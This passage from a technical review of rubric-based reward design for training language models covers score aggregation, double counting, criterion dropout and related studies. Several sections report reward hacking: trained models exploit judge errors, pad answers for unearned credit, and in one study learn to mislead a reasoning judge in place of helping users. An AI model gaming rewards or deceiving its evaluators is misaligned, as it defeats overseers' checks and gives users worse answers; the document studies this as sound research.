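Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.1. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because a tighter length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1.

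Scoring the whole checklist at once recovered 38 per cent of the loss, and grouping recovered 32 per cent. Most of the loss remained under every method, so the choice of aggregation explains only part of it.

The grouped reward contains no overall score, yet it came within 1.8 points of the whole-checklist score, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. For this model, most of the benefit of implicit aggregation may come from not letting criteria offset one another, which a formula can also do. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the sum scored 29.5, the grouped reward about 41 and the overall score 47.6. The wider gap between the last two is better evidence that the overall score contributed something the groups didn't.

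The size of the loss also depends on which judge measures it. A second judge, from the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards, scored appropriateness at 78.0 for the untrained model, 69.8 for the model trained on the sum and 77.8 for the model trained on the overall score. By that measure, implicit aggregation did almost no harm, but the two judges may miss the same problems because they are related.

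On a common set of appropriateness criteria, implicit aggregation beat the sum by 5.1 to 5.9 points in general dialogue but only by 0.5 to 3.2 in science. The science criteria often require a full derivation rather than a mention, so the sum rewarded less filler. On writing tasks, training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

### What the rubric leaves out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum and varied the judge. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was supposed to measure. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

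A model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. In medicine, the share of newly earned credits that all three reference models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. Many of these rejected credits resemble the vacuous credit that Fan and Yoon found, such as credit for a claim the answer never made. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

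But a stronger judge is still limited to the criteria in its rubric. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6 per cent rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training with the stronger judge, the model's answers almost tripled in length. The share of inclusion criteria it satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

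Without seeing the rubric, the three reference models then compared answers from before and after this training. Each model marked both answers from 1 to 7 on five features, then gave each answer an overall mark, which it was told need not be the average of the five. The models judged every pair in both orders to reduce the effect of which answer came first.

| Average mark | Before training | After training |
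|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The reference models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they did not. Their overall judgments thus showed a loss of quality that the training rubric did not measure.

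Part of this result may come from the judges' instructions, which were to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. But all three judges agreed on the direction. Mahmoud and colleagues also found about as much agreement between the models and medical and science experts as human graders reach with one another. However, the experts had graded individual criteria, so this check doesn't validate the overall verdicts.

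On HealthBench questions, the overall mark fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5 per cent of the weight rewards avoiding something. That balance can't explain the smaller fall in the overall mark, because the model had trained on the original rubrics and the judges saw no rubrics. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

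A short list of extra features might have revealed the same loss. The five feature marks fell by 0.79 on average, compared with 1.02 for the overall mark, so most of the fall corresponds to qualities the judges had already marked separately. The overall mark captured information that the training rubric missed, but it may have added little beyond those five features.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests adding the missing quality to every checklist, as a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 when the criterion scores were summed, and from 36.7 to 44.1 when the whole checklist was scored at once. Changing only the aggregation gained 10.7 points, adding only the criterion gained 8.2, and doing both gained 18.1. Since the gains nearly add up, incomplete rubrics and compensation between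 criteria look like largely separate problems. However, the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so this measure favors it.

Judges that see no rubric also disagree about whether training made answers worse. In the same study, two models compared science answers from before and after training on the sum. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2 per cent and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the extra material as worth the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. A developer who relies on one judge's overall verdict therefore accepts how that judge weighs completeness against focus.

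### Holistic judges under training

A model trained on an overall score can learn to exploit the judge that gives it. This couldn't happen in Mahmoud and colleagues' work, because they used the overall verdict only to check the trained model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, every chat model trained on scores from judges that didn't reason first eventually exploited those judges. The reward kept rising while scores from the stronger judge fell. Using larger judges for training delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

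Giving such a judge a rubric for each question, which amounts to implicit aggregation, improved its agreement with the stronger judge on fixed answers, but models trained on its scores still exploited it. The advantage of implicit aggregation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may therefore not last, since that training ran for 300 steps and Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200. The two studies used different models and judges, however, so the same decline might not occur.

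Models trained on scores from judges that reasoned before scoring also got high marks from the stronger judge, but when Liu and colleagues read one such model's answers, they found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of helping the user. The same tactics worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, so high marks from a judge not used in training don't prove that the answers are good. Rewriting the stronger judge's instructions to target the tactics didn't fix the problem, and a new criterion against such answers could fail in the same way if the same judge applied it.

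## How a summed reward counts the same quality twice

Some developers train on the sum of a rubric score and an overall score, because a rubric misses qualities that nobody listed and an overall score can reward whatever impresses the judge. The sum responds to more qualities than the rubric does, but it also changes how much the listed ones count.

### Effective weights

Suppose a developer wants accuracy and clarity to count equally, and a judge's overall score follows the pattern

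$$H = 0.6A + 0.3C + e$$

Here $A$ and $C$ are the accuracy and clarity scores, and $e$ is the remainder, the part of the overall score that they don't predict. If the developer adds up all three scores, the total is

$$A + C + H = 1.6A + 1.3C + e$$

The developer gave accuracy and clarity a weight of 1 each, but their effective weights are 1.6 and 1.3. In general, suppose feature $i$ has a direct weight of $w_i$, and the overall score has a weight of $v$ and rises by $b_i$ for each extra point on the feature. The feature's effective weight is then $w_i + v\,b_i$.

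Double-counting changes the features' relative weights only if the judge weights them in different proportions than the developer does. If the overall score were $0.45A + 0.45C + e$, both features would have an effective weight of 1.45, so an extra point of accuracy would still be worth the same as an extra point of clarity. But the remainder, $e$, would still have a weight of 1, so an unlisted quality would count for less relative to the listed ones.

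### Adding only the remainder

The developer can restore the intended weights by subtracting the predictable part of the overall score before adding it:

$$A + C + (H - 0.6A - 0.3C) = A + C + e$$

The ibuprofen answer scored 9 for accuracy, 8 for clarity and 4 overall. The predictable part of the overall score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.8, which leaves a remainder of 4 − 7.8 = −3.8. Adding the remainder to the accuracy and clarity scores lowers the total from 17 to 13.2. The answer loses almost four points for the missing advice, and accuracy and clarity each count once.

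The repaired total expands to $0.4A + 0.7C + H$, so the developer could get the same result by lowering the direct weights and leaving the overall score unchanged.

Landy and colleagues' halo correction removes the overall rating from the feature ratings. The method here subtracts in the opposite direction, so the features keep everything they share with the overall score. If a confident tone raised the accuracy and clarity marks, that increase stays in the total.

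The repair is also incomplete when the feature scores are noisy. Suppose the overall score measures true clarity perfectly, while the clarity score is true clarity plus an error with the same variance. The regression slope is then only 0.5, so the remainder still contains half of true clarity. Adding the remainder to the clarity score gives true clarity a weight of 1.5, but reduces the error's weight from 1 to 0.5, because the remainder cancels half of the error.

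### When the remainder is mostly noise or bias

Adding the remainder at full size can make a forecast much worse, as the ratings in Goldberg's study of psychologists show. With ratings and diagnoses both scaled to variance 1, his averages imply that a regression would give the remainder of a typical psychologist's rating a weight of about 0.11. Adding it at full size to the best linear forecast from the questionnaire scores would raise the error variance from 0.79 to 1.10, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting the average for every patient. Any weight above about 0.22 would make the forecast less accurate than leaving the remainder out.

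Bias is a greater danger in training, because a language model can learn to exploit it. Suppose the overall score is $0.6A + 0.3C + 0.2L$, where $L$ is the answer's length, and the three variables are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Length accounts for 8 per cent of the variance in the overall score but for all of the variance in the remainder. If the developer also rescales the remainder to the same variance as the feature scores, length gets a weight of 1, the same as accuracy.

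A developer can check for both problems before training by scoring the same answers again and running the nested-model test with length in the baseline.

### Fitted and fixed weights

Fitted weights correct for this double counting automatically, but they don't necessarily show how much users value each quality. If users' judgments equal $A + C + e$, a regression on accuracy, clarity and the overall score gives weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 1, even though users value accuracy and clarity equally.

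If the analyst replaces the overall score with its remainder, the weights become 1, 1 and 1 and every prediction stays the same. In an ordinary regression, then, the replacement only makes the weights easier to interpret. If the regression penalizes large weights, as the one Go and colleagues used does, the replacement can also change the predictions. In a sum with hand-set weights, it changes the total.

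Fitted weights offset the overlap only while the overall score keeps the relation to the features that it had when the weights were fitted, and training can change that relation. If every answer ends up with the maximum overall score, as happened with most of the chat models that Liu and colleagues trained on direct scores, the fitted total ranks answers by $0.4A + 0.7C$, so clarity counts for nearly twice as much as accuracy. The unweighted sum, $A + C + H$, would then weight the two equally.

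### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

An early system that fitted its weights around a holistic score came from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on how helpful answers were. It couldn't tell a good refusal of a dangerous request from a rude one, or from an answer that supplied the dangerous material. They added a weighted sum of rule features to its score:

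$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, and each $\phi_i$ is a feature with weight $w_i$. Most features are a language model's estimate of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it contains judgmental language". Five others are probabilities that the answer belongs to a broad class, such as "ideal". Each of these is the product of the probabilities of the relevant statements, so the features overlap with one another as well as with the reward model.

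To set the weights, they generated four answers of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by a written policy. For each pair, the penalty was

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The reward model's score is already in the total, with its coefficient fixed at 1, while the fit adjusts the rule weights. If the reward model already favours polite refusals, the rule against judgmental language needs less weight. The method therefore compensates for overlap, though only as far as the rankings require.

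Because the reward model's coefficient is fixed, the fit can't reduce the part of its score that the rules don't cover. If the reward model gives higher scores to long refusals and no rule covers length, the fit can only outweigh that effect with larger rule weights. The rule weights are also specific to the reward model used in the fit, so a developer who replaces that model should fit them again.

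In an appendix, Mu and colleagues compare these weights with hand-set ones, which ran from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with disallowed content. They used the hand-set weights both as they were and multiplied by ten.

| Weights | Balance of safety and willingness to answer (F1) | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.1% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 93.1% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 92.9% | 67.5% |

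The F1 figures have standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9, so they hardly distinguish the methods. The style figures differ greatly, probably because the reward model's score swamped the small hand-set weights. The hand-set versions used only the class features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting.

A plain sum can still improve training. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a language model explain people's or other models' preferences between answers, extract rules from its explanations and merge the duplicates. They then added ten times the share of rules an answer satisfied to the reward model's score. The factor of ten put the two on roughly the same scale. The rules and the reward model came from the same preference data, so they probably overlapped heavily. Even so, training on the sum gave a length-controlled win rate of 21.6 per cent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0,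 a test of chat models, compared with 15.1 per cent for training on the reward model alone.

The judge credited a rule only if the answer was also concise. This may explain part of the gain, although a simple length penalty reached only 16.2 per cent. Wang and Xiong compared the sum with training on the reward model alone, but not with fitted weights or the remainder, so the result doesn't show whether the overlap did any harm.

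### The repair tested in training

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested a version of the repair. They grouped the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and used a Bradley-Terry reward model as the holistic score. They trained Qwen3-4B with five different rewards. The table shows the average Arena-Hard v2.0 result late in training, when models tend to exploit a rubric most.

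| Reward | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.4 |
| Reward model only | 77.1 |
| Rubric plus reward model | 78.1 |
| Rubric dimensions and reward model on a common scale, averaged | 78.1 |
| The same, with overlap removed | 79.6 |

Removing the overlap added about 1.5 points to either kind of sum. The table has no margins of error, so a difference of this size could be chance. The method also removes overlap among the rubric dimensions, because it puts the scores in a fixed order, with the reward model last, and replaces each one with the part that the earlier scores don't predict. No version in the table removes only the overlap between the reward model and the rubric.

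It also rescales every remainder to the same variance, which can shift a lot of weight to the holistic score. Take a single rubric score $A$ and a reward model's score $P$, each with variance 1, that correlate at .6. The remainder of $P$ is $P - 0.6A$, which has a standard deviation of 0.8, so the new total is

$$A + \frac{P - 0.6A}{0.8} = 0.25A + 1.25P$$

The plain sum gives the two scores equal direct weights, while here the reward model's weight is five times the rubric's. Since the reward model alone beat the rubric alone by almost ten points, giving it more weight might have helped even if double-counting did no harm. A plain sum with a larger weight on the reward model would test this.

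Xia and colleagues limited the test to chat because suitable reward models for science and medicine were not readily available.

### Repeated requirements within a rubric

The same problem arises without a holistic score when several criteria cover the same point. In one medical rubric, about an elbow injury in young children, three of the 16 criteria require the answer to say that the injury becomes less common after age five. With equal weights, that fact counts three times.

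Repeating a criterion also affects the error in the total. Suppose a rubric scores accuracy once and clarity twice, and each score has an error variance of 1. If the errors in the two clarity scores are independent, they add 2 to the total's error variance. If the errors are identical, they add 4. Halving both clarity scores restores the intended weight in either case, but the second score improves the measurement only if its error is at least partly independent of the first's.

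Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, express this as a limit on how often a weighted rubric picks the worse of two answers:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the errors. For $m$ equally good criteria with equal weights, whose errors all correlate at $\rho$, the bound is the same as for $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent criteria. Twenty criteria with errors correlated at .2 give about the same bound as four independent ones, and adding more at that correlation never makes the bound better than it would be for five independent ones.

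Recursive Rubric Decomposition tries to reduce the overlap between criteria in two stages. A language model drafts criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers, then splits any criterion that more than two of the answers satisfy. One filter discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The process stops when the filters have rejected too many new criteria.

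The second stage sets the weights to $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This is equivalent to removing the correlations between the scores and then weighting the results equally. If two criteria are near-copies that correlate at .9, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all three have variance 1, the weights are 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The copies together count 1.45 times as much as the third criterion instead of twice as much, so the method removes only about half of the excess weight.

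The researchers estimate these correlations without knowing which answers are better, so the weights can't be used to distinguish repeated criteria from different qualities that tend to occur together. If careful writers give both the right dose and the right warning, the criteria for dose and warning lose weight even though they check different things.

The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better answer on two benchmarks.

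| Rubric and weights | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Drafted from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights from a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Recursive decomposition, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the improvement over using no rubric came from the criteria. The correlation-based weights scored 3.3 and 2.5 points higher than equal weights, but only about one point higher than weights chosen by a language model. That roughly one-point gain amounts to about three of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench and more than 100 of the 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The methods ranked in the same order with a second judge.

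*MatrixReward* (2026) also accounts for correlations between criteria when setting weights. Its method averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for importance weights set in advance and 61.5 for a method that used the spread of each criterion's scores but ignored correlations.

A score that varies more has more influence at the same weight. When Xia and colleagues gave their five dimensions equal weights, the Arena-Hard result fell from 67.4 to 64.8. When they first put each dimension on a common scale within each group of answers, it rose to 72.5. A developer who wants features to count equally therefore has to equalise their spread as well as their weights.

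### Dropping criteria at random

Another approach leaves repeated criteria in the rubric but scores answers on a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). All answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset, so their rewards stay comparable. *Rubric Dropout*, the paper that describes this method, is meant to stop a model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion.

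Repetition weakens this protection. If a rubric states a requirement $r$ times and each copy drops out independently with probability $f$, the requirement disappears only when every copy does, with probability $f^r$. With three copies and $f = 0.5$, the requirement disappears in 12.5 per cent of steps. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears in 50 per cent of steps, also with $f = 0.5$.

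Neither independent nor block dropout removes the extra weight. Each copy is present half the time, so a requirement stated three times contributes an average of 1.5 copies per step, compared with 0.5 for a requirement stated once. Yang and colleagues show that dropout multiplies every criterion's expected contribution by the same factor, which has no effect once the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Dropout does change the variation between steps. If each copy has a weight of 1, the variance of their combined weight is 0.75 with independent dropout and 2.25 with block dropout.

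Qwen3-8B trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its answers to new questions. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. Block dropout added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Block dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both subjects.

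The largest of these gains, 2.8 points for the four-billion-parameter model in medicine, is also the least reliable. This is the only case in which the researchers trained each version twice. Block dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, and independent dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The reported gain compares the later run of each, but the averages differ by less than one point. The two runs of independent dropout differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any reported advantage of block dropout.

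Xia and colleagues compared ordinary dropout with their own method, which puts the dimensions on a common scale. On Arena-Hard, dropping half the criteria scored 69.5, while their method scored 72.5. In medicine, where the rubrics covered the dimensions more evenly, the two performed about equally well. These results fit the arithmetic, since only their method changes the average weights.

### Criteria that depend on one another

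Some criteria overlap because one makes sense only if another holds. An answer shouldn't earn credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such relations as a graph in which arrows run from a condition to the criteria that depend on it. Their method, GEAR, reduces a criterion's score when its conditions probably fail:

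$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's probability that criterion $i$ holds, and the product covers the conditions that criterion $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit kept if condition $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply when $j$ fails. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for good use of evidence but only 0.1 for the truth of that evidence, which is a strong prerequisite. The credit for using evidence then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25.

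Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks when trained with GEAR, 66.4 with the ordinary weighted sum, and 64.0 with a rule that cancels all credit when a condition fails. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

However, GEAR isn't designed for repeated criteria, and its formula doesn't remove their extra weight. If two criteria state the same requirement and no arrow connects them, both count in full. If someone instead marks one as a strong prerequisite of the other, an answer that scores 0.9 on both gets 0.9 + 0.83 = 1.73, and one that scores 0.1 on both gets 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.13. The gap is 1.6, the same as with the ordinary sum and twice the gap for a single criterion.

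### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. Instead of adding up points, Rubric Response Theory looks for the overall quality that best explains an answer's whole pattern of passes and failures. An answer of quality $z$ passes criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

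where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A network predicts both from the text of the prompt and criterion. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the verdicts, combines the product with a prior distribution for quality, and uses the most probable $z$ as the reward.

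Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the verdicts are independent once the answer's quality is known. A repeated criterion breaks this assumption because its copies pass or fail together for reasons unrelated to the answer's general quality, so the product counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has two equally difficult and discriminating criteria, one for advice on combining the drugs and one for a reminder to read the leaflet. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and a prior variance of 1, an answer that meets either criterion alone has an estimated quality of 0. If the rubric lists the reminder twice, the estimate rises to 0.28 for an answer with only the reminder and falls to −0.28 for one with only the advice. A designer using a weighted sum could split the reminder's points between its copies, but this method's reward doesn't use the assigned points.

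The network could in principle offset the repetition by giving the copies lower discrimination. But it learns from quality estimates that the copies have already influenced, so it may overestimate their discrimination instead.

The method scored 1.7 points higher than training on the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets, with one training run for each. It can also use fewer judge calls by choosing the criteria expected to be most informative about quality. With half the usual number of criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all of them. Repeated criteria could reduce that saving, since the model counts a copy of a criterion it has already checked as new evidence.

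### Keeping the two scores apart

A developer can also use a holistic score without adding it to other scores. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use one to select training pairs in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*. They start from a criterion, such as citing primary sources, generate questions where that criterion might matter and collect 20 answers to each. One judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion. A second judge, which doesn't see the criterion, scores each answer's general quality.

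The first check tests whether the criterion matters for the question. It takes the difference in mean general score between answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't, and divides it by the standard deviation within the groups. A question passes if the result is between 0.5 and 2. A smaller result suggests that the criterion is irrelevant, and a larger one suggests that the contrast is trivial or an artefact of having few scores.

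The second check applies to pairs of answers. If the preferred answer leads by $\Delta_A$ on the criterion and by $\Delta_B$ on general quality, the attribution ratio is

$$AR = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers require a ratio of at least 0.6 and positive gaps on both scores, then rank the pairs by $AR \times \Delta_B$. This product equals the smaller of the two gaps, so a pair can't make up for a small lead on one score with a large lead on the other. A pair with gaps of 4 and 3 ranks at 3, and one with gaps of 1 and 6 fails the ratio requirement, though both have gaps that add up to 7.

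Qwen3-8B did better when trained on 20,000 pairs chosen this way than on 35,000 pairs that people had labelled, scoring 68.6 against 66.5 on AlpacaEval and 74.5 against 59.0 on a creative writing test. The two datasets contain different questions and answers, and each figure comes from one training run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the scores separate.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the criterion caused the difference in general quality. One answer may cite better sources and also be much clearer than the other. If it leads by 4 on sources and by 3 on general quality, the ratio is 1 even if the general judge's scores differed only because of clarity. Both judges are the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using different prompts doesn't make the judges' biases independent, so a tone that the model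 favors could widen both gaps.
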